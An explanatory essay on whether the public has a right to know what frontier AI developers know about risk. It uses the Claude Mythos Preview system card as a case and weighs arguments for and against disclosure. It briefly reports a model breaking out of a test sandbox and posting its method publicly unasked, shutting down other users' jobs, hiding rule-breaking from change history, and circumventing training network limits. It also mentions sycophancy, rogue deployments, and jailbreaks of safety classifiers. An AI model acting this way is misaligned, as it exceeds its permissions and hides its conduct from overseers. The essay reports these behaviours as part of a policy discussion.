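# Public Access to Information about AI Risks: Company Communications and Independent Disclosure

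## What do AI companies know about risk that the public does not?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Today these are large models that can write software, answer expert questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The developers themselves warn that a model might help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or might act against its users' instructions. They train the models, run the tests and keep the logs, so they hold most of the evidence on how likely these harms are. What the public learns depends largely on what they choose to publish.

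Much of what AI companies publish about risk appears in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is published with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card normally comes out around the time of a model's release, but staff may have been working with the model for some time by then. This use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release, is called internal deployment. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the most advanced systems often go through it first.

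### One model, from training to announcement

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a useful case because the company wrote so much about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model runs to more than 240 pages, includes some unflattering details, and is the source for nearly everything outsiders know about the model's early history.

The earliest evidence came from training, in which a model attempts a vast number of tasks and leaves a transcript of each attempt. Anthropic had an older model summarise several hundred thousand of these transcripts, and researchers searched the summaries for odd behaviour. In about 0.05% of training episodes, Mythos Preview tried to get round the network restrictions on its training environment to download data that would shortcut the task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. Normally only a company's own researchers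 see such material, but the percentages became public in April.

Results during training also suggested a large jump in general ability, which worried Anthropic enough to add a step. Staff could use earlier models as soon as those models had done well enough on tests run during training. This time, Anthropic withheld the model from most staff for 24 hours while safety and security specialists ran about a dozen quick checks. They found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing unintended goals. Research leaders reviewed the resulting recommendation, and wide internal use began on February 24. By Anthropic's account, the evidence and the decision stayed inside the company.

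The 24-hour check missed the most serious incidents that followed. During internal use, Anthropic observed "a few dozen significant incidents", nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed test computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user. In under 0.001% of interactions, an early version broke a rule and then tried to conceal it, once by keeping its edits out of a file's change history. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them. It also found that the check had put too little pressure on the model in long working sessions, which most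 concerned the company. The evidence at this stage was monitoring logs and staff reports, which outsiders do not ordinarily see.

Before April, Anthropic gave versions of the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and to a small group of pilot users. In one external test, an early version completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that no other frontier model had finished and that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. Such tests measure what a model can do, so they do not by themselves show what it has been doing on the developer's own systems.

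The wider public learned of the model through an accidental leak. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune on March 26, reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. One, a draft announcement, described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model. By then, staff had been using it for 30 days, and the official announcement came 12 days later. The article covered the model's abilities and the launch plan, but the incidents became public only with the system card.

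Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview although it gave access only to selected partners, for defensive security work. It had never before published a card for a model it did not put on general sale. Companies usually publish a card when they release a model, so a company that kept a model for internal use might never publish one. Anthropic also issues Risk Reports, which assess its models together. The February 2026 report covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, although staff were using Mythos Preview before the end of that month.

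### Four kinds of non-public information

AI developers have information that the public lacks about their systems' capabilities, test results, safeguards and incidents. Outsiders have a much better chance of discovering some of this information than the rest.

Once a model is on sale, anyone can test its capabilities (what it can do), so a developer's silence about them matters less. Before then, outsiders depend on the developer or on a tester with early access. Even after release, outsiders cannot get some evidence about capabilities, such as how much a model speeds up the developer's own work, unless the developer discloses it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites one such disclosure, in which Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview.

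Test results are the measurements behind a developer's claims, together with the methods that produced them. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card at all. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety testing. Published scores are also less informative than they used to be. Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company now relies more on trends over time and on its staff's impressions, which it describes as subjective and not necessarily reliable. Outsiders have little way of checking those impressions.

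Safeguards are the filters, monitors and access limits meant to prevent or detect harm. Developers have reason to keep the details from attackers, but this secrecy can also hide weaknesses. David Rein of METR, an organisation that independently tests frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company.

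Incidents are things that have gone wrong. When a model is public, its users can notice them. For example, OpenAI's testing missed that a 2025 update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people too readily, but anyone using the chatbot could see it. When a model is used only inside a company, the evidence is limited to what employees see and what the logs record. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues more generally that external deployment, unlike internal deployment, generates signals that outsiders can observe. Incidents in internal use are therefore probably the hardest of the four kinds for the public to learn about. They may also be the most informative, since the versions of Mythos Preview that caused trouble in internal use had looked acceptable in earlier checks.

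### What outsiders cannot see before release

Charnock and colleagues propose what developers should disclose about the models they use internally. They count a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks", which shape the developer's own research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. Previous authors had counted only models that nobody outside the company could use, but Charnock and colleagues include models on public sale because these can also have privileged access inside the company. With this access, a model that pursued the wrong goals, or that an attacker had tampered with, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data used to train its successors.

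Outsiders can see very little of this work. A customer of a public model cannot tell whether the developer lets a stronger one run for minutes or for days without a human steering it, how many employees may use that model, what share of the company's computing goes to it, or whether anyone has tried to fool its monitors. The paper proposes questions for developers about this missing information, grouped under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The usage and governance questions go beyond the four kinds of information described above because they cover how the company behaves as well as how its models do. No question is specifically about incidents, although Charnock and colleagues agree that reports of recent ones would help outsiders judge how often risks turn into events.

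They do not expect companies to answer everything, and pick out four questions that would tell outsiders a lot at little cost:

- Which concerning behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and by what method?

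Reports would come every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in internal use. Tying them to releases would not work well, because developers can retrain and redeploy internal models continuously, and some internal work isn't connected to any particular product.

Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure has drawbacks. Figures on computing could alert rivals to a coming model or push them to speed up, and a description of a monitor could help someone evade it. A company that must publish what it finds may also decide not to look too closely. They propose giving the public a high-level summary and sending the detail to regulators and trusted evaluators. This addresses many of the objections, but it helps oversight more than public access, and for now they let developers decide what goes into each version.

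The paper acknowledges that a developer could understate the risk from a system that nobody else can examine, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because written claims may count against a company if they later turn out to be false. That seems optimistic for internal systems, since false claims about them may never be discovered unless someone with access investigates.

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make these very hard to stop. Participation was voluntary, and any company could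 have withdrawn partway through without the public knowing. The companies also approved which of their non-public information METR could publish.

### The delay between capability and announcement

It is uncertain how far the public's knowledge of AI capabilities lags behind that of the companies. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a post online by April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that companies were then usually announcing a new frontier capability about three to nine months after they first had it. He offered no data. His larger concern was artificial general intelligence, which he defined as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He predicted that the leaders of any project that built one would try to keep it secret for longer, for fear of a public backlash, rivals and being shut down.

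Later evidence is relevant to Kokotajlo's guess but doesn't settle it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after wide internal use began, about half of Kokotajlo's lower figure. But he counts from when the capability first exists, and Anthropic had seen signs of it earlier, during training, so the delay by his measure was at least six weeks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes the usual period of internal use before a possible release only as "weeks or months".

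Records of outside testing give a few more minimums for how long developers had a model before releasing it, since a developer must have some version of the model before outsiders can test it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles these from public documents. An AI model did the research, and a human spot-checked it. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its launch, but the date they got access is not public. Testers had versions of GPT-4o roughly two and a half months before its release in May 2024. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025.

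GPT-4 probably falls within Kokotajlo's range. The other cases could fall within it or short of it, depending on how long each company had the model before giving testers access. Developers give such dates for only some of their models, so the sample may not be typical. A delay of a few months is plausible for some models, but these dates do not establish that three to nine months is the norm. The gap could also widen. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company whose AI speeds up its own research has a strong incentive to protect that advantage, so some important systems may never reach the public.

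### How the information gets out

Developers release risk information on their own terms mainly through company reports, especially system cards, and outside groups now score how complete those reports are. Laws require some further reporting, often to governments first. California's SB 53, as Charnock and colleagues note, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Independent disclosure occurs when someone other than a company's authorised spokespeople makes risk information public. Independent evaluators such as METR test models or examine safety practices, and publish what their agreements with the companies permit. Employees see problems first-hand and can take them to a regulator, the press or the public. Current and former staff of AI companies demanded this freedom in the 2024 Right to Warn letter. Journalists find and check material that companies had not meant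 to release, as Nolan did with the Mythos draft. Affected third parties can describe what an AI system did to them. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was in this position in 2026 after the hacking incident listed among the investigations in METR's *Featured Research*.

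## Why might the public have a right to be told?

People who want AI companies to publish more about risk mostly rely on four arguments, which appeal to consent, democracy, the danger that companies will misreport their own evidence, and the practical benefits of scrutiny. The arguments support different amounts of disclosure to different audiences, and the last doesn't establish a right.

### Consent to risk

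The first argument applies a principle from medicine to AI. A doctor has to explain the dangers of an operation before the patient agrees to it.

1. People have a right to know about a serious risk that someone else exposes them to.
2. Frontier developers expose the public to serious risks.
3. Therefore, the public has a right to know about those risks.

The second premise is disputed. Developers warn of serious harm, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, found that experts disagreed widely about dangers such as AI-enabled biological attacks. Some thought harm on that scale was decades away, and others that it could come within months. This uncertainty weakens the premise less than it might seem to. Doctors, for example, tell patients about side effects that probably won't occur, and they can explain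 how unsure they are.

A bigger problem with the comparison to medicine is that patients can refuse an operation after hearing the risks, but individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. Someone who has never used a chatbot could still catch a disease engineered with AI. Telling that person about the risk does not obtain their consent, any more than a letter about a new chemical plant obtains the consent of its neighbours. Real consent would require both disclosure and some collective way to refuse, such as a regulator that can block a release.

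This objection does not rule out a right to a warning. People who cannot stop a risk can sometimes reduce their exposure to it, as a hospital does when it repairs its software before an attack. They can also complain, sue or vote. A warning needs only a plain account of what could go wrong, how likely it is and what to do about it, which is much less than a 240-page system card contains. But everyone at risk has a claim to it, including people in countries that have no say over where the developers are based. A company that gives the warning still cannot treat the public's silence as agreement.

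### Democratic judgement

If individuals cannot refuse a risk, citizens might refuse it together, through their governments. That is one reason for the second argument.

1. Citizens should be able to judge their government's policy on AI.
2. They cannot do so without the relevant facts about what AI systems can do and what risks they carry.
3. Companies hold many of these facts and keep them private.
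4. Therefore, citizens have a claim to the facts that bear on policy.

It is widely accepted that democracy depends on an informed public. *Conclusion* (Watson, Aslama Horowitz and colleagues, 2024), the last chapter of a book on rights to information and knowledge, describes equal rights to trustworthy information as basic to theories of democracy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) applies this idea to AI. It was written by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed that year. They agreed that democratic deliberation is "simply impossible" if the public has no idea what companies are building, and argued that an uninformed public might support harmful laws or do nothing when action was needed.

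Kwon (2025), in *Democracy in the Dark*, adds that secrecy can also hurt the companies. He cites the 2008 financial crisis, which grew partly out of securities and risk models that few people understood and led to reforms that many in finance considered too strict. The example is at most weak evidence, since those critics were themselves subject to the reforms.

"Impossible" is too strong, because voters always judge policy on incomplete information, and they debated SB 1047 at length without knowing what was happening inside the companies. The second premise holds only for facts that could change a reasonable person's view of a policy. The Foundation for American Innovation commentary proposes that developers disclose one such fact, that a model has reached a major new capability, without explaining how. They could do this anonymously through a government institute. An anonymous announcement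 would still let citizens judge how fast AI was advancing, but they could not hold a particular company to account.

A more serious objection is that democracies already tolerate secrecy. Voters rely on the people they elect to read intelligence reports for them. On this view, companies could brief legislators or regulators in confidence, and the public would judge those officials by their results. This arrangement is reasonable when the officials are independent of those they oversee and know enough to ask good questions.

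In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo predicts that only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the first artificial general intelligence was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected executive branch officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He expects the company to bring in the White House partly for protection, because a president who already knew about the project and approved of it would tend to see a whistleblower as a traitor. The officials best placed to check the project would then share the company's interest in secrecy. He thinks the most likely result is a system with the wrong goals that its makers believe is safe. If they did succeed in controlling it, they would have enough power to take over the government.

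Kokotajlo once thought that openness would intensify the race between developers and that someone careless would win it. He now believes that rivals will race as hard as they can anyway, and that foreign governments will learn the secrets before the public does. He cites as a precedent the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He wants companies to publish their best internal test results and a "safety case", a reasoned explanation of why the system does not endanger the public. He also wants them to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to internal models, and to let employees criticise the safety case in public without prior approval. He does not want companies to release model weights, the trained parameters that would let anyone run a system.

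Kokotajlo concedes that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, though he thinks project leaders will exaggerate this risk. A commenter on the essay questions the benefit, arguing that whoever chose a superhuman system's goals would have power over it and that nobody has a reliable method for combining the preferences of all humanity. An informed public might therefore be unable to stop a government from seizing control. This is a good objection to the claim that openness would spread power, but a weaker objection to the claim that outsiders might notice a mistake in the safety case. Kokotajlo's argument depends heavily on his forecast that such systems are coming soon and that companies can hide them, and he says he is not confident in it.

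### Private evidence and financial interest

Tobacco and oil companies are the best-known examples of businesses that understood a danger and misled the public about it. Bommasani and colleagues cite both in arguing for transparency.

Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. In 1954, cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while the research they funded in private supported the link. One executive wrote of the strategy, "Doubt is our product". The companies lobbied for a one-line warning on packets and against stronger ones, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to release the evidence. In a 1998 settlement, the four largest manufacturers agreed to payments that estimates put at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

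In the oil industry, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down climate risk, six months after an engineer had warned its internal task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Bommasani and colleagues put the accuracy of ExxonMobil's internal warming projections at 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

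The general argument drawn from these cases is:

1. A company that profits from a product and holds private evidence of its dangers has both a motive and an opportunity to misreport them.
2. Frontier developers are in this position.
3. Outsiders cannot reliably detect misreporting unless they can examine the evidence.
4. Therefore, someone outside the company should be able to examine it.

The first premise establishes a motive and an opportunity, and the two histories show that some companies have acted on them. Bommasani and colleagues chose these histories as examples of failure, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. They also don't accuse AI companies of behaving in the same way. They note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, but that it is too early to know whether the companies' conduct will match their words.

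The comparison with tobacco also fails because AI companies publish alarming results about their own models, whereas tobacco companies did not volunteer that their cigarettes might kill people. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Such disclosures are evidence against simple concealment, but they do not remove the conflict of interest. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also promotes its abilities, and a company could have reasons to overstate some risks and understate others.

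By the time tobacco and oil companies were promoting doubt, their own findings agreed with those of independent scientists. No such agreement exists for the gravest AI risks, so a developer that stresses uncertainty may be describing the evidence honestly. This makes misreporting harder to prove.

The argument is stronger for AI in one respect. Researchers could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers without seeing company files, and academic scientists could model the climate themselves. But when a developer uses an AI model only internally, outsiders cannot study it without the developer's permission. The kind of independent evidence that exposed the earlier deceptions might therefore never exist for AI.

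"Someone outside the company", in the conclusion, need not mean the public. The tobacco case suggests that publication alone would be a weak remedy, because the industry confused smokers even though independent research had been published. Bommasani and colleagues draw the same lesson and recommend independent verification as well as disclosure.

### The benefits of scrutiny

The fourth argument is about consequences.

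1. Wider scrutiny finds errors that a company has missed.
2. Companies that expect scrutiny take more care.
3. These benefits outweigh the harm that disclosure does.
4. Therefore, companies should disclose what they know about risk.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed version of this argument. It sets three goals for reporting: to make the people who handle AI risks more aware of them, to give developers an incentive to adopt safer practices, and to give regulators enough information to respond well. Under its proposal, developers would report test results, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and incidents, including near misses. Government specialists could then ask for more information or run further tests. Other developers could check their own models for the same problem, and independent experts could advise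 both government and developers. Less careful companies would have to invest more in safety because outsiders could compare them with the rest.

Kolt and colleagues would not send developers' reports to the general public. Details of current and planned training would go only to governments, while information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. This is sensible if the aim is to find errors, because most people could do little with the results of a biosecurity test. Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, argue that policy should often favour disclosure to everyone, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms.

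Ordinary users noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI's tests had missed, but it took an expert with privileged access to find the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring. Judging from the known cases, large numbers of people seem to help most when a problem is visible in everyday use, and expert access seems to help most when it isn't.

How much scrutiny helps overall is uncertain. Kokotajlo suggests that his proposals would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the study of safety cases and models, but he doesn't explain how he got these figures. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of transparency are diffuse, indirect and often hard to measure. Better evidence may come from older disclosure programmes such as the US Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of industrial pollution. The third premise also depends on how much harm disclosure does, for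 instance by helping attackers, and if that harm outweighed the benefit, the argument would support secrecy.

### A right to know and a benefit from knowing

A person can benefit from information that nobody owes them. An investor would gain from reading a company's private forecasts, but that gives the investor no right to see them. The philosopher Lani Watson (2018), in *Systematic epistemic rights violations in the media*, uses the term "epistemic rights" for rights to goods such as information, knowledge and truth. Her example is a patient who has taken a diabetes test. The patient has a *privilege* to know the result, which means only that no duty forbids it. The patient also has a *claim-right*, which means the doctor has a duty to provide the result and not to misstate it.

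The public already has the privilege of knowing about AI risks. The dispute is over whether it also has a claim-right, and against whom. *The Right to Know* (Watson, 2021) ties such rights to enforceable duties, as Joshua Habgood-Coote explains in his review, *Watson, Lani The Right to Know*. Walter Horn's review in 3:16 AM, *Lani Watson, The Right to Know*, describes one of Watson's examples, in which a woman suspects that her spouse is having an affair and wants a friend who knows the truth to tell her. If the friend has promised to tell her, she may insist on it. Without a promise, the friend may still have a duty to tell her, but it doesn't follow that she has a right to enforce that duty.

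On this reasoning, companies strengthen the public's claim when they promise transparency, as several did in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The claim against companies that have made no such promise needs another basis. Pogge (2005), answering a question on a philosophy website, proposes that a right to know usually requires a certain relationship between two parties and a strong interest in the information. He gives the example of a woman whose partner has HIV. The public's relationship with a frontier developer is far more distant, but in both cases one party exposes the other to danger, which seems to be the feature that matters most. The consent argument, if narrowed to a right to be warned, therefore looks like the best basis for a claim-right against companies. The argument from the benefits of scrutiny shows only that disclosure would be useful.

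Watson also holds that someone can have a right to know something without being able to know it, so the public's claim does not fail simply because few people could follow a technical safety report. She also distinguishes *infringing* a right from *violating* it, which means infringing it without justification. A doctor who misinforms a patient to prevent some greater harm infringes the patient's right, but does not violate it if the infringement is justified. Similarly, a company could accept that the public has a right to risk information and still have good grounds to withhold some of it.

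Watson prefers to base rights on people's status as human beings rather than on their well-being, but critics have questioned whether the distinction between rights and benefits is as firm as she needs. Horn asks how anyone could decide whether the friend's duty is enforceable without estimating the good and harm that enforcement would do, and he notes that Watson leaves some room for such considerations. If he is right, the benefits of scrutiny help determine which rights exist, and the fourth argument matters more than it first appears. *Epistemic Rights, Moral Rights* raises a different objection, that a separate epistemic right seems to add nothing if ordinary morality already explains why the doctor must share the test result. This matters for philosophical theory but makes little difference here, since a moral right to risk information would place the same duty on a developer.

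### Who owes the duty?

Watson believes companies can owe such duties directly. *With the intent to defraud or mislead* (Watson, 2021) examines Purdue Pharma, whose salespeople told doctors that the risk of addiction to its painkiller OxyContin was below 1%. Purdue advertised twelve hours of relief per dose, but it never published a study in which about half the patients needed more of the drug before the twelve hours were up, and it didn't test shorter intervals. Watson concludes that Purdue failed in its duties to give accurate information, to take other people's findings seriously and to seek out vital facts about the drug. The duty to seek information is especially relevant to AI, because a right that covered only existing test results would give developers a reason not to test.

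The parallel with Purdue is incomplete, because Purdue's victims were doctors and patients who relied on its product, while most of the people a frontier model might harm have no dealings with its developer. A moral duty to inform the public is also very different from a legal one, and human-rights law does not create that legal duty for companies, because its treaties bind states.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Watson cites, gives everyone the right to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas". Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which unlike the declaration is a treaty, obliges the states that joined it to respect this right. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, interprets the article as including access to information that public bodies hold. This can extend to private organisations that carry out public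 functions, but selling or researching AI would not ordinarily count as a public function. States may restrict the right by law where necessary for certain purposes, including national security. The United States has ratified the covenant, but declared that its main articles do not take effect in American courts without further legislation.

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 is more specific. Its members, mostly European and Central Asian states, must provide environmental information on request. When there is an imminent threat to health or the environment, their public authorities must immediately give the people who may be affected any information they hold that could help those people prevent or limit the harm. This is close to the right to a warning, but most AI risks would fall outside it because the convention covers environmental matters. The United States is not a member, and the convention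 asks member governments only to encourage companies to inform the public directly.

*Guerra and Others v. Italy*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1998, is the nearest thing to a precedent. Forty women lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory where an accident in 1976 had put 150 people in hospital with arsenic poisoning. They complained that the authorities had not told them about the dangers or what to do in an emergency. The court rejected their argument from freedom of expression, saying that the freedom to receive information does not oblige a state to collect and spread it on its own initiative. But it found that Italy had violated the women's right to respect for private and family life, because they had lacked the information they needed to judge the risk of staying.

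The women's case was against Italy because that court doesn't hear cases against private companies. A similar claim about AI would also have to be against a government, perhaps one whose own testers had found a dangerous capability and not disclosed it. It would probably be harder to win, because the women could point to a particular factory and a previous disaster, while the danger from a frontier model is much less certain and is spread over millions of people.

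The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on companies whose operations carry severe risks to report how they address those risks, but the principles are not legally binding. To bind a developer directly, a legislature has to put the duty into national law. Even a national law may not get the information to the public. Italian law already required hazardous factories to report to the authorities, and the authorities to inform local residents. The factory submitted its safety report in 1989, but the women still had not received the essential information when the factory stopped making fertiliser in 1994.

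## When is it right to withhold information about AI risks?

Hardly anyone wants AI companies to publish everything they know. Even Kokotajlo, who argues for far more openness, would keep model weights secret. The usual reasons for withholding information are that disclosure would expose trade secrets, help rivals, make staff less frank, frighten the public or help people who want to cause harm. Most of these reasons justify withholding only some facts.

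### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper distinguishes several forms. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all that a skilled person needs. For example, anyone who hears that a nuclear bomb has been built learns that building one is possible. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. People who want to do harm have many methods to choose from, and public discussion of the ones experts fear most helps them narrow their search.

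A record of an AI model explaining how to make a biological weapon would be a data hazard. Withholding it is easy to justify, because hardly anyone needs it to judge the risk. Withholding the fact that the model can give such help is harder to justify. That fact might draw a malicious person's attention to the model, but it is also what the public most needs to know. The added danger is probably small. If the model is sold to the public, such a person can find out by trying it. If only the company's staff can use it, the knowledge is of little use to anyone who can't steal the model or get access through an insider.

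Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, but he does not try to measure how common or serious such hazards are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. Clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable. When the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, the book became a bestseller.

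Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is broad enough to include harm to people who deserve no protection. For example, a tip to the police is an information hazard for the burglar. His list also includes the risk of embarrassment and the risk that a competitor will obtain a firm's intellectual property. A company that wants to hide a fact therefore needs to do more than call it an information hazard. It also needs to say who would be harmed and how. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, so someone without a stake in the company should check its answer.

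### Trade secrets

Developers spend heavily on research that rivals could copy cheaply if they knew how it worked. Disclosing some risk information would reveal part of that research. Charnock and colleagues note that a description of how staff use internal models could expose valuable working methods, and that details of how a company divides its computing power could expose its research strategy.

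Most risk information is less sensitive than this. A rival gains little from learning that a model deleted someone's files or that a company's safety tests were inconclusive. When information is sensitive, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a general description or a relative measure instead of exact figures. For example, a developer could report that the share of its computing power devoted to internal models had doubled, without saying how much computing power it had. It could also tell auditors which family a model belongs to and publish that information after a short delay.

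Sometimes a trade secret is itself evidence of danger. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. Suppose a company found a more efficient training method that made this reasoning unreadable. The method would be a valuable secret, but the loss of a safeguard would concern everyone. The company could disclose the loss without revealing the method. An outside evaluator might still need to see the method in confidence to judge whether the safeguard could be restored.

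### Security

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, which a thief could run without the developer's monitoring or access limits. AI 2040, a scenario about the future of AI that includes policy plans, recommends publishing nearly all AI research but protecting the weights, because leaked weights would speed up secret projects and make misuse more likely.

Developers also have reason to hide how their defences work, but this justifies withholding less than it might seem to. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch particular violations. A general account of the training will rarely help an attacker, unlike a precise description of a monitor.

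A company can keep a safeguard secret from attackers and still let selected outsiders test it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The testers found several ways round them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. A company could later tell the public that outsiders had found serious weaknesses, and say whether it had fixed them, without describing the attack.

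### Rivals and races

Disclosing computing figures might speed up a race between developers even if it reveals no trade secret, but it is uncertain how much secrecy would slow the race. Bostrom suggests that in military research, leaks may increase as a country gets further ahead, and that it might be unable to keep weapons secret if they are more than about one generation ahead of its enemy's. Faster research would then leave the lead unchanged while both sides acquired more destructive weapons. If AI companies are in the same position, a leader that relies on secrecy to stay ahead may only cause dangerous systems to be built sooner.

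AI 2040 goes further and argues that openness could weaken the race between AI companies. Better algorithms are now a company's main advantage over its competitors, so each has a strong incentive to look for them. If every company had to publish its algorithms immediately, a discovery would bring little advantage. No company would have much reason to adopt a training method that made its models harder to monitor, since its rivals could copy it right away.

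This argument works only if everyone has to share. If only one company published its algorithms, it would help its rivals catch up, and they would have as much reason to race as before. Fear of a race is therefore a fair reason for a single company to withhold its methods and perhaps its exact computing figures. It is a poor reason to withhold information about incidents and test results, which would help a rival much less in building a better model.

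Charnock and colleagues also warn that if companies publish how they govern their internal models, each could cite a competitor's weaker rules as a reason not to improve its own.

### Candour inside the company

People who expect outsiders to read their words may be less willing to express doubts. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets US interest rates. The study found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts of the committee's meetings discouraged members from voicing dissent, and publication seemed to make the debate worse. At an AI company, staff might avoid writing down a worry about a model, or managers might skip a test that could embarrass them. AI 2040 accepts that its own proposal could encourage this kind of "safety theater".

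How honestly a company reports risks may depend on the type of document it publishes. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* warns against relying mainly on safety cases, which argue that a model is safe. Researchers who have to write one will tend to look for reasons why the model is safe and will be under pressure to make the company look good. This is especially worrying because the company probably wouldn't stop if the argument failed. Redwood Research prefers a risk report, which gathers the important evidence for and against danger without having to reach a verdict. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, the views of relevant employees and places where the evidence is too thin to rule out a risk.

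Critics could reply that a developer should have to show that its model is safe before proceeding. Evidence about new models is often sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. A risk report that finds no compelling evidence of danger then sounds like permission to continue, even where a safety case would fail and suggest stopping. Redwood Research agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases and that criticism would not lead to strong action. It suggests that a company might include a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticise it.

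This is a forecast about how researchers and governments would behave, and Redwood Research offers no data to support it. A risk report also doesn't remove the pressure to play down bad news. Redwood Research would ideally have outsiders write the report from inside the company, but it admits that staff might then share less with one another because they fear what the outsiders would publish.

The concern about candour is still a better argument for protecting discussions than for hiding results. The interest-rate study was about transcripts that showed who had said what. An AI company could keep drafts and meeting notes private while publishing its test results, its incidents and an anonymous account of any serious disagreement among its staff. Managers could still avoid running tests that might produce embarrassing results, so outsiders also need some say in what the company tests.

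### Fear of panic

Officials sometimes hide a danger because they expect the public to panic. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, representatives of the plant's operator did not tell residents, or even government officials, how serious the situation was. According to Clarke's *Panic* (2002), they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". A note added later to *Fear of Fear* (2003) reports that some officials and experts knew the 2004 Asian tsunami might be coming but issued no warning because they thought a warning might cause panic.

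Disaster researchers have found little support for the fear that people will panic. Clarke, a sociologist, reviews about fifty years of research and concludes that frightened people rarely lose control or harm others to save themselves. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told him that there were only "a very few marginal instances" of panic in nearly 700 field studies. A 1977 fire at a Kentucky nightclub killed 165 people, but Clarke thinks panic probably caused none of the deaths. More people would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

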